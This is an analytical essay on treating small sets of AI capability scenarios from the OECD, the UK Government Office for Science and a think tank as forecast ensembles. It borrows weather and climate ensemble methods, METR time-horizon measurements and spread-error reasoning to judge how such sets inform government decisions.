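# Small ensembles of AI capability forecasts for governance decisions

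## What a small forecast ensemble is

A forecast ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity, which a forecaster issues together to show how uncertain that quantity is. The idea comes from meteorology, where large weather services have issued ensembles since 1992. Governments planning for artificial intelligence now use documents that look similar, each with three to five accounts of how capable AI systems will be by some date. The OECD published four AI trajectories in February 2026, and the UK Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios in June 2026.

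An official in a science ministry might have to decide, early in 2027, whether to fund a national laboratory, opening in 2030, to test AI systems. The official has four accounts of what AI will be like by then. In one, progress stalls soon. In the others, it slows down, keeps its recent pace, or speeds up until AI systems carry out projects that would take a human expert years. The ministry can build only one laboratory. A laboratory planned for a stall may be useless if progress is rapid, and one planned for rapid progress may waste most of the money. A governance user is anyone who must make a decision based on such forecasts, whether an official, regulator, legislator or company board member.

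### The basic terms

Each forecast in an ensemble is called a member. All members must cover the same measure, for the same systems, at the same date. Suppose each of the four accounts includes an estimate of the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best public AI system of December 2030 will complete in half of its attempts. Purely for illustration, suppose the estimates are 40, 160, 2,000 and 20,000 hours.

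The spread is how far apart the members are on a stated scale, and it depends heavily on which scale is used. In hours, the distance from lowest to highest is 19,960, and nine-tenths of it lies between the top two members. In doublings, the distance is log₂(20,000/40), or about nine, and the gaps between neighbours are 2, 3.6 and 3.3, so the top two members are no longer unusually far apart.

A member may carry a weight, which is the probability or importance that someone gives it. If the weights are probabilities, they can be checked for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Meteorologists call this reliability. The *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives an example in which reliable forecasts state a 70% chance that the temperature will pass a threshold, and it does so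 in 70% of those cases. Checking this takes many cases, but a set of accounts of 2030 can be compared with only one outcome. In *On Some Aspects of Ensemble Prediction*, Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2009) call it meaningless to judge an ensemble forecast on a single case, with exceptions for extremes such as an outcome far outside the spread.

An ensemble's information cutoff is the date after which its makers stopped using new evidence. It can fall months before publication if the document needs review and sign-off. A fixed ensemble is one whose forecasts are not revised after it is issued, whatever new evidence arrives.

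Official AI documents do not use the word "ensemble". The OECD and the UK office present sets of scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and its writers choose it for what it teaches, often without giving it a probability. There is also no established research field on small ensembles of AI forecasts. Calling a scenario set an ensemble is an outsider's reading, which seems fair to the extent that governance users treat the set as the range in which AI capabilities will fall. An official who has to set a budget will probably treat it that way, whatever warnings the foreword contains. However, weather ensembles have properties that scenario sets lack, and the word may lead readers to assume that scenario sets have them too.

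### Where the idea comes from

A weather model is a program that computes, step by step, how the atmosphere changes from a starting state. Nobody can observe that state exactly, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, a small initial error sometimes grows into a large one within days.

Edward Epstein's *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969) kept the laws of the atmosphere deterministic and described the starting state with probabilities. His method calculated directly how the means, variances and covariances of the model's variables change over time, according to the conference talk *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (2014). This is practical only for very simple models. Du and colleagues (1997) describe ensemble forecasting as a finite approximation to Epstein's method, in which forecasters run the ordinary model several times from slightly different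 starts and use the collection of results in place of the full distribution. Short histories often credit Epstein with this idea, though it was not his method. Du and colleagues credit Leith, in 1974, and Hoffman and Kalnay, in 1983, with showing that it works better than a single run.

From November 1985, the UK Met Office made monthly forecasts from just seven runs, whose starting states lay 12 hours apart. Palmer, who led that work, believes it was the first real-time probabilistic ensemble built on numerical models of the atmosphere (*The ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, 2018). ECMWF and its American counterpart, the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, began issuing ensemble forecasts operationally at the end of 1992 (Buizza, *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"*, 2018). Sivillo and colleagues (1997) say the forecasts became part of ECMWF's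 daily routine in May 1994. The standard ECMWF ensemble has 51 members. One starts from the best available data and uses the unaltered model, and the other 50 have small changes to the starting state and the model.

Weather centres use a step called data assimilation between one forecast and the next. They adjust a short forecast from the previous run towards newly arrived observations, then start the next run from the result. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives the example of the noon forecast, for which the institute takes a six-hour forecast calculated at 06:00 and corrects it with the noon observations. Without the correction, the model would drift away from the real atmosphere. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation describes the same loop and adds that forecast quality depends crucially on the accuracy of the corrected starting state.

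A weather ensemble is also fixed once it is issued, but a new one soon replaces it. Of the seven global systems that Buizza surveyed in 2018, six ran twice a day and one ran four times a day. A government's set of AI accounts usually has no replacement planned. If AI systems in 2028 have already passed the level that the lowest account gives for 2030, that account remains in the document, and a reader who does not follow AI closely has no way of telling that it is already wrong.

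### Four things it resembles

A single scenario gives the official one future in detail and no idea of how wrong it might be. Adding a confidence rating can indicate that a large error is likely, but not what kind. Palmer gives the example of the storm that forecasters missed in southern England in October 1987. Even if they had known that their forecast of a fairly mild day was likely to contain a large error, they would have had no reason to warn of hurricane-force gusts. If they had seen a storm in one member of an ensemble, they would have known what kind of error to worry about. This is the best argument for giving an official several written-out futures instead of one with a caveat.

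A full probability distribution covers every possible value, so the official could read off the chance that the figure for 2030 exceeds, say, 100 hours. Three of the four illustrative members lie above 100 hours, but that 75% share is not an estimate of the chance. Counting members this way is roughly legitimate in weather forecasting. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (Roberts, 2026) describes the members as, to a good approximation, independent draws from one distribution, given the observed starting state. Such members are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The official's four accounts run from slow to fast because an author picked them to do so. If the author had added a fifth account, of a slightly milder stall, the share above 100 hours would have dropped to 60% with no new evidence about AI.

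The reason weather centres use ensembles also does not carry over neatly. Talagrand and colleagues point out that nobody can write down a probability distribution over even a thousand variables, and weather models have a million or more. A forecaster predicting only a number of hours could state the distribution directly, by giving one value that the result has a 10% chance of falling below and another that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. Four written accounts therefore need a different justification. AI in 2030 also involves costs, adoption, regulation and who controls the systems, and an account can show how these fit together, which a distribution over hours cannot do.

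The spread of a small forecast ensemble mostly reflects what its editors thought worth including. In a large forecasting crowd, dozens or thousands of people each answer the same question, so the spread shows how much they disagree, as long as nobody selects among their answers.

Finally, a continuously updated forecast changes whenever relevant news arrives. Its user always has a current view, but plans based on the March forecast may no longer match the forecast in June. Ensembles reduce this problem in meteorology. Buizza cites results in which forecasts for the same day, issued 24 hours apart, changed less with an ensemble than with a single run. A fixed ensemble does not change at all, which is convenient for a document that several departments will cite for years, but is also the main reason to distrust an ensemble that is a few years old.

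### Borderline cases

One author's best and worst cases form a very small ensemble if they are the highest and lowest number of hours the author thinks plausible. Often, though, "best" and "worst" describe how well things turn out for people. For example, AI cures diseases in the best case and puts millions out of work in the worst. Both cases may assume exactly the same capability, and then their spread as capability forecasts is zero.

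Suppose three experts say that "human-level AI" will arrive in 2028, 2031 and 2045 respectively. The first means a system that passes tests in most office subjects, the second means one that can do AI research unaided, and the third means one that is cheaper than people at every job, including physical jobs such as plumbing. These forecasts are not an ensemble because they are about different events. All three experts may expect the same future, in which case the 17-year gap would reflect only their different definitions. If all three gave dates for the same definition, their answers would form an ensemble, perhaps one with hardly any spread.

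A collection of reports from different years also fails as an ensemble because the forecasters had different information cutoffs. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in January that the length of task AI systems could complete had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it first published its measurements. If two forecasters held identical views about the rate of progress but wrote at opposite ends of that period, the later one would have started from a task length about six times longer. A user comparing their reports would mistake the difference in cutoff for disagreement.

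Accounts that assume different policies are harder to classify. If one of the four assumes that governments restrict the sale of advanced chips and the others assume they do not, it addresses a different question from the others, namely what AI will be like if sales are restricted. Such a set can help in comparing policies, but part of its spread comes from choices that governments have yet to make, and the official should not mistake that part for uncertainty about the technology.

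### The time horizon

Most accounts of future AI are in words, and readers can take the same words to mean quite different levels of capability. One way to make an account more precise is to give a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure at METR, and it soon became a standard basis for forecasts. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article published by Transformer in January 2026, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

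To measure it, METR needs tasks of known length. The version of its task suite from January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI system then attempts every task several times. Its success rate tends to fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the decline. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve as

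$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers that the fit finds for each AI system. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast success falls off with length. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

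$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a system with *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1, the curve predicts 80% success on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. With *β* = 0.5, the 50% horizon is still four hours, but the 80% horizon drops to 15 minutes. A forecast that gives only the 50% horizon is therefore not enough to determine how reliable the system would be on shorter tasks.

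A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the system works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates on individual tasks can also be far from the horizon's 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

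The same multiple can also represent different steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data and let the relation between the time humans take on a task and its difficulty for AI curve to fit the data. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Doublings are still a convenient scale for the spread of an ensemble, but two gaps of three doublings may represent different amounts of progress.

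The estimates are also noisy. According to METR's March note, the choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The data are weakest for long tasks. In METR's January suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a length based on timed human attempts; METR estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model released that February. Growth rates seem more reliable than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every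 variation tried. The doubling time might still change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that the available data could not test.

A time horizon forecast also needs to specify the version of the test. When METR moved to its January 2026 suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Two members that forecast "the time horizon in 2030" on different suites are forecasting different things, as were the experts with different ideas of human-level AI.

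The metric is a limited guide to how AI would perform in jobs. METR compares its task lengths to the time a new hire or freelance contractor would need, since an experienced employee who knows the project would often be faster. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. The November update provides similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

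In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark implies, and that the gap is growing. The first claim fits METR's own findings about messy work. The second rests partly on OpenAI's figures for June to October, a short period from which to infer a trend.

How much this matters depends on the decision. An official planning a laboratory to test AI systems for hacking ability cares about technical tasks with checkable results, so the time horizon is a reasonable quantity to forecast. A labour ministry preparing for the loss of office jobs would need ensemble members that forecast something else.

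## Choosing the members

Once a ministry has chosen the quantity it wants forecast, it can get the forecasts in three ways. It can draw them from one distribution, roughly as a weather centre does, ask editors to select a few futures that differ sharply, or collect whatever forecasts other people have already published. All three methods can produce four or five members ranging from slow to fast progress, but agreement among three of four members means something different in each case.

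### What agreement between members means

If the members are random draws from one distribution, as in weather forecasting, and the real outcome is one more draw from it, a reader can estimate the probability of an event by counting the members in which it happens. With only a handful of members, the estimate is rough. With four, the outcome is equally likely to take any of five places in the ranking, so it has a one in five chance of falling below all of them.

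*Lessons from climate modeling on the design and use of ensembles* calls this the "indistinguishable" view, since nothing sets the outcome apart from the members. The article contrasts it with "truth plus error", in which forecasts are right on average and each misses by an error of its own. Agreement would then be much more informative, because independent errors tend to cancel. If *n* independent members have sample variance *s*², the variance of the error in their mean is

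$$V = \frac{s^2}{n}$$

so sixteen members locate the truth twice as precisely as four. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) applies this formula to climate models, but concedes that its central assumption, that the average of all possible models equals the true future climate, may be optimistic. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) considers neither view entirely satisfactory. One objection to truth plus error is that modellers could make a forecast more precise just by adding models.

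When editors choose scenarios for contrast, the number that share an outcome reflects only the editors' choices. Agreement among all the scenarios is more informative, but only if the editors looked for a future that would break it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists continued increases in AI capabilities among its key findings, and capabilities do increase in all five of its scenarios. However, the office had defined the lowest score on its capability scale as systems "substantially more capable" than today's, so none of the five could have shown a standstill. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) published four months earlier, does include a standstill scenario. The office's evidence about AI supports its finding well, but the agreement of its five scenarios adds nothing to that evidence.

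Climate scientists have the most experience with collected forecasts. Research groups around the world run their own models under common assumptions and send the results to a shared archive. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) discusses these collections, which are usually called "ensembles of opportunity". Membership depends on which groups are interested and have the money and computer time, so the sampling is "neither systematic nor random". The next collection could therefore give a different answer even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

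The models in the archive also resemble each other. Groups borrow components, rely on the same theoretical shortcuts and tune to the same observations, and some have submitted two versions of one model. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but shared errors remain however many models join. *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement in externally forced climatic responses* notes that shared code makes the effective number of models smaller than the actual number, which can lead to overconfidence. A standard formula gives a sense of how much smaller. If every forecast has the same error variance, and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, then averaging *n* forecasts helps as much as averaging

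$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, five forecasts are worth 1.7 independent forecasts, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

Collected forecasts can also cover too little of the range of plausible outcomes. Each climate group submits its best guess, and usually nobody has the job of exploring the extremes. In the collection that Tebaldi and Knutti reviewed, the models put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 2.0 to 4.5°C, while most studies using other methods gave a substantial probability to higher values, perhaps 6°C or more. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, concluded that users should widen the spread. Not everyone accepts that this collection was too narrow, partly because the answer depends on whether one expects the truth to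 lie at the centre of the models' results or to fall among them as another model's result would.

Weighting climate models by quality has not solved the problem of choosing them. Tebaldi and Knutti compare counting every model equally with a method that gives more weight to models that match the present climate and whose results are close to the others'. Under one emissions scenario, the equal count gave a 33% chance that Mediterranean winters would warm by more than 3°C by the end of the century, and the weighted method gave 1%. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as reporting in 2021 that no universal, robust weighting method was available.

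An official who downloads every set of AI scenarios also ends up with an ensemble of opportunity. Besides the OECD and UK sets, there are five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. All three sets include a future in which progress speeds up dramatically, but their agreement is probably worth much less than agreement between three independent teams. Hobbs drafted the OECD paper and contributed to the think tank's project, and the UK office thanks Hobbs, among other outside experts, for review and advice. The fastest OECD and UK scenarios also both contain the words "AI-guided robots can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments".

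### How the authors built the three sets

The UK office made its first set in 2023, drawing on more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and described two plausible but extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. As part of a technique called morphological analysis, the office then tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

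This process used likelihood mainly to rule out implausible combinations. A plausible combination could be chosen because it differed from the others, even if the experts thought it much less likely than one that was left out.

The 2026 edition has six uncertainties because the office separated AI's effect on jobs from adoption. Two extremes for each would give 64 combinations, but the counts of 32 and 13 and the vote are from the 2023 set. The office also revised the scales, rewrote every scenario using new evidence and expert advice, and added a scenario called Augmented Growth, with new themes, to balance risks with opportunities.

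Hobbs and colleagues started from trends instead of combinations. They reviewed the literature on AI progress up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts, eight from universities and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. They asked each expert what level of performance they expected by 2030, what evidence supported or contradicted that expectation, and whether different abilities would improve together. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the draft scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated measured trends to give each scenario rough task lengths, using different growth assumptions for each.

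The four OECD scenarios are called Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They describe AI with nine indicators, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, each scored from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning roughly human level. In all four, the indicators keep advancing at about their current rates relative to each other. That could easily be wrong, so each scenario has two variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than the others. Progress Continues, for example, has a Forgetful AI variant and a Digital-Only AI variant, in which AI has very limited physical abilities.

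Counting the variants as members would give an ensemble of twelve, but several hardly differ from their parent scenario. AI as a Narrow Tool, a variant of Progress Stalls, raises the score for problem solving from 2 to 3 and leaves the other eight scores unchanged. The variants are more useful for checking whether a plan depends on one ability. For example, a ministry preparing for robots in care homes could test its plan against Digital-Only AI.

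The OECD paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios, but its interviews also gave some indication of likelihood. The experts expected capability levels that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though all of them considered a wide range of levels plausible, and some found even superintelligence plausible by 2030. Giving the four scenarios equal weight therefore departs from what the experts expected.

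The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change important decisions. It kept the nine that were most causally independent of each other and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. This gave 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with feedback from 20 experts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents the five resulting scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ mainly in the speed of progress and how many organisations control it, and each has more than one ending.

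The think tank is unusually open about its exclusions. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse, saying this was "not because it is unlikely". The team found futures with misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Ruling out one pair of answers to two of the nine questions removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The team also considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

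### Five scenarios but three levels of capability

The 2026 UK set scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties. A higher score is not necessarily better, since a 5 on displacement, for instance, means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
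| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability column has only three different values. The Government Office for Science says openly that its scenarios fall into three technological trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and much of the text on capability is the same within each pair. Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ in why progress slowed, but reach nearly the same level. (The pattern is specific to this edition; the 2023 set had four different capability scores.)

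An official who counts scenarios would conclude that progress slows in 40% of futures, continues in 40% and takes off in 20%. If the editors had split Take-Off into two scenarios, one where AI systems stay under control and one where they escape, the share for take-off would have risen to 33%. The four scenarios that stop short of take-off use only two descriptions of capability, each of them twice, so they don't represent four separate opinions about it.

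The same set works better for a labour ministry because job displacement takes five different values, one for each scenario. An ensemble's effective number of members depends on how much the scenarios differ in the column that matters for the decision, so a user should check that column before relying on the stated number.

The table also shows which combinations are missing. The highest capability appears only in Take-Off, alongside the worst security and the worst cooperation, so a reader cannot tell how much of that scenario's danger comes from the AI systems and how much from the arms race around them. The office acknowledges that adoption could stay low despite high capability, for example because of laws or organisational habits, but none of its scenarios has this combination. Five scenarios cannot cover every combination of six uncertainties.

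### Leaving out UK policy

The UK scenarios deliberately contain no new intervention by the UK government. This lets departments test any policy against the same background. If a scenario already included a licensing law for AI developers, a ministry could not use it to find out what such a law would change.

The drawback is that none of the scenarios describes a future the office expects. The first edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Yet in the Transformation Economy scenario, AI pushes unemployment to recession levels and the UK government takes no new measures in response. A department that budgets for that unemployment rate is therefore assuming that no other department will act.

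How much this matters depends on the quantity being forecast. UK policy probably has little effect on how capable the leading models are, since most of them come from American and Chinese companies, but it could have a large effect on adoption, jobs and security within the UK. The capability column is therefore closer to an ordinary forecast than the rest of the table.

The exclusion is also incomplete. In Augmented Growth, allies including the UK and the other Five Eyes countries have established shared safety standards, which British officials would presumably have had to negotiate and sign up to. A ministry cannot use this scenario to test whether the UK should join such an agreement, because the scenario assumes that it already has.

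Hobbs and colleagues instead allow policy as one possible cause of a stall or an acceleration, alongside technical limits, investment and public attitudes. That makes their scenarios more realistic as forecasts, but it also means that the spread between them partly reflects policy choices.

### Contrast or representativeness

An editor can choose members that differ as much as possible or members that represent what is likely. Scenario planners usually prefer contrast, arguing that the purpose of a set is to test plans and that a plan needs testing in the conditions where it might fail. A representative sample can easily miss those conditions. If a future that would ruin the ministry's laboratory has a 10% chance, four independent draws have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of missing it, whereas an editor can include it deliberately. This argument for using contrast to test plans seems right to the extent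 that editors know what would make the plan fail.

Planners also argue that nobody knows the distribution a representative sample would have to represent. The Government Office for Science describes the future of AI as deeply uncertain, and holds that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve this kind of uncertainty. This goes too far, because even weak information about likelihood is useful. The office itself rewrote its scenarios in response to three years of data. The OECD's interviewees had little confidence in their predictions, but they could still say what they expected, and their answers favoured two of the four scenarios.

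It is also hard to decide which contrasts count. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes scenarios that expose the weaknesses of a proposed policy from scenarios that span a diverse range of futures, and offers a method for combining the two aims. A diverse set can still have little contrast for a given decision, as the UK set does for anyone who cares only about capability. Selecting for contrast by judgement may also produce less contrast than intended. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg) measured the diversity of the IPCC's emissions storylines and found that it could have been higher. Lempert (2013) observes that most scenario practice has little grounding in the behavioural and decision sciences, so planners have little evidence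 that their approach works.

Forecasters start from the budget. A precaution that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* in some future pays off on average only if that future has a probability above *C*/*L*. If preparing the laboratory for a take-off costs £20 million and would avoid a loss of £100 million if one happened, the threshold is 20%. An official cannot learn from a set chosen for contrast whether the probability is 5% or 50%. Counting the UK scenarios gives exactly 20%, but only by accident of editing. Climate researchers have made this sort of calculation with collected models. Tebaldi and Knutti describe work from 2001 that gave each of 17 models one vote and used the resulting shares as probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis.

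The planners reply that some decision rules need no probabilities. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* discusses one such rule, minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. But a single extreme member can determine which option that rule selects, so someone still has to judge whether that member is plausible enough to include, and that is a judgement about probability.

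Forecasters also expect readers to count scenarios, whatever warning the foreword contains. If so, a set that misleads when counted is a hazard. They may be wrong about this, since a clear warning might be enough to prevent the mistake. Choosing scenarios for contrast is more worrying when the people choosing also prefer scenarios in which things go wrong. For example, the think tank's scenarios include powerful open-weight models only where people misuse them on a large scale. If a ministry used that set to decide whether to restrict such models, almost any test would favour restriction, even if restriction were a bad idea.

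Building a representative set is feasible, at least for a single quantity. Forecasters could state a distribution for the time horizon of the best AI system in 2030, divide it into four equally likely parts, and write one scenario for the middle of each, at the 12.5th, 37.5th, 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles. Each scenario would then stand for a quarter of the probability, and readers could estimate probabilities by counting scenarios, to the extent that the forecasters are well calibrated. But the set would include nothing beyond the outer two scenarios, so it would not serve a regulator worried about a catastrophe with a 5% chance. The method also becomes unwieldy when the scenarios have to represent six uncertainties at once.

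Some rules from vaccine policy would help under either approach. At the request of a World Health Organization committee, den Boon, Jit and colleagues (2019) wrote *Guidelines for multi-model comparisons of the impact of infectious disease interventions*, which recommends searching systematically for models, fixing the inclusion criteria in advance, and reporting which suitable models did not take part and why. Editors of AI scenarios could similarly publish the combinations they rejected, with the votes. Readers could then see whether a missing future was implausible or only less interesting.

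On balance, it seems better to choose members for contrast, as long as someone supplies the weights separately. Once a take-off scenario carries a stated probability of, say, 10%, the official can use it both to test the laboratory plan and to decide how much to spend on precautions, even though the editors included it for its shock value. The members should differ in the quantity on which the decision depends. The weights should apply to ranges of that quantity rather than to stories, because the UK scenarios are not mutually exclusive and the OECD's do not cover every possibility. For the UK set, that means weighting ranges around the three capability levels, not the five narratives. If nobody is willing to supply weights and the decision is mainly about how much to spend, the official would be better off with a representative set, or with the distribution itself.

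## How far apart the members should be

Weather forecasters aim for ensemble members that differ from each other about as much as the real outcome differs from them. An editor who wants more contrast can use the same rule to decide when to stop making the slow future slower and the fast one faster.

### Spread and error

Suppose that the *n* members of an ensemble, and the outcome too, are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The mean of the members misses the centre of that distribution by an error with variance σ²/*n*. The outcome lies away from the centre as well, with variance σ². The expected squared gap between the two is therefore σ²(1 + 1/*n*). The sample variance of the members, *s*², averages σ² over many forecasts, so

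$$\mathrm{E}\left[(\bar{x}-y)^2\right]=\frac{n+1}{n}\,\mathrm{E}\left[s^2\right]$$

where *x̄* is the mean of the members and *y* is the outcome. Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, derives the relation in this way. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, note that independence isn't needed, as long as the members are exchangeable with the outcome. With fifty members the factor is 1.02 and forecasters can ignore it. Leutbecher recommends including it for ensembles of about 20 or fewer, and with four members it is 1.25.

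If the members are too close together, the outcome falls outside their range too often. Even with a calibrated ensemble of four, the outcome falls outside the range 40% of the time, with a one in five chance at each end. If the members are only half as far apart as they should be, and all the distributions are bell-shaped, an official who plans only for futures inside the range would be unprepared about 63% of the time.

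Members that are twice as far apart as they should be reduce the figure to about 23%, but almost any plan for the laboratory will fail in at least one of them. The official may then pay for precautions against very unlikely futures, or decide that the forecasters know nothing and ignore them.

A weather forecaster could avoid most surprises by issuing the full range of past weather as the forecast for every day. Leutbecher points out that this would be perfectly reliable on average, but too broad to be skilful. Forecasters therefore aim for the narrowest spread that is still reliable.

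Leutbecher describes a comparison of ten-member operational weather ensembles from the Canadian, American and European centres in May and June 2002. All three had too much spread at the start of the ten-day forecast and too little later. The right spread therefore depends on the forecast horizon, and an ensemble of AI forecasts can be too wide for next year but too narrow for 2030.

An ensemble can also be poor even when its spread matches its error. Dirkson and Buehner show that two faults can cancel. For instance, the average spread may match the average error even though the members vary too much from one forecast to the next and track each other more closely than they track reality. If a comparison of spread and error appears to show too little spread, forecasters who increase it can improve the test result while making the forecasts worse.

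Nobody can run this test on forecasts of AI in 2030, because there will be only one outcome. But anyone can still use the relation in reverse, by calculating the error that a given spread implies and judging whether that error is believable.

### The OECD's four growth rules

The OECD's scenarios come with enough numbers to try this. Hobbs and colleagues took the time horizon for software tasks, which had been doubling about every seven months, and extended it to mid-2030 under four different rules. If the first doubling takes *T* months, and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, then *k* doublings take

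$$m = T\,\frac{1-q^{k}}{1-q}$$

months. Progress Slows has *q* = 1.3, so each doubling takes 30% longer. Progress Accelerates has *q* = 0.9, so each takes 10% less time. In Progress Continues every doubling takes seven months, and in Progress Stalls the horizon stops at twice its starting value.

The starting value is the horizon of GPT-5, which the annex gives as 217 minutes in the text and 137 minutes in a table. The table agrees with METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes, and 217 may be an error in copying that time. The published results also fit 137 minutes, since eight doublings from there give 24.4 days, close to the scenario's 24 days. Eight doublings from 217 minutes would give 39 days.

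Eight doublings of seven months each take 56 months, roughly the time from the paper's information cutoff in October 2025 to mid-2030. Applying each rule over that period gives the following results.

| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | Task length in hours | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 1 | 4.6 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 4.7 | 58 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 8 | 585 | 24 days |
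| Progress Accelerates | 15.3 | about 90,000 | over 1 month |

Hobbs and colleagues did not extend any path beyond one month, because they assumed that the time horizon stops being a useful indicator there. That is reasonable, given how few long tasks anyone has timed, and the 90,000 hours in the last row is about 50 years of full-time work for one person. But the cap also hides most of the distance between the two fastest scenarios. They are 7.3 doublings apart under the rules, but the published figures are 24 days and "over 1 month".

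The decision about where to stop the chart greatly changes the forecast error that the ensemble implies. The four uncapped members have a standard deviation of 6.1 doublings. If they were a calibrated ensemble, the spread-error relation would put the typical error of their mean at 6.1 × √1.25, or 6.8 doublings, which is a factor of about 110 in task length. With the fastest member placed exactly at the one-month cap and nothing else changed, the typical error would be 3.8 doublings, or a factor of 14.

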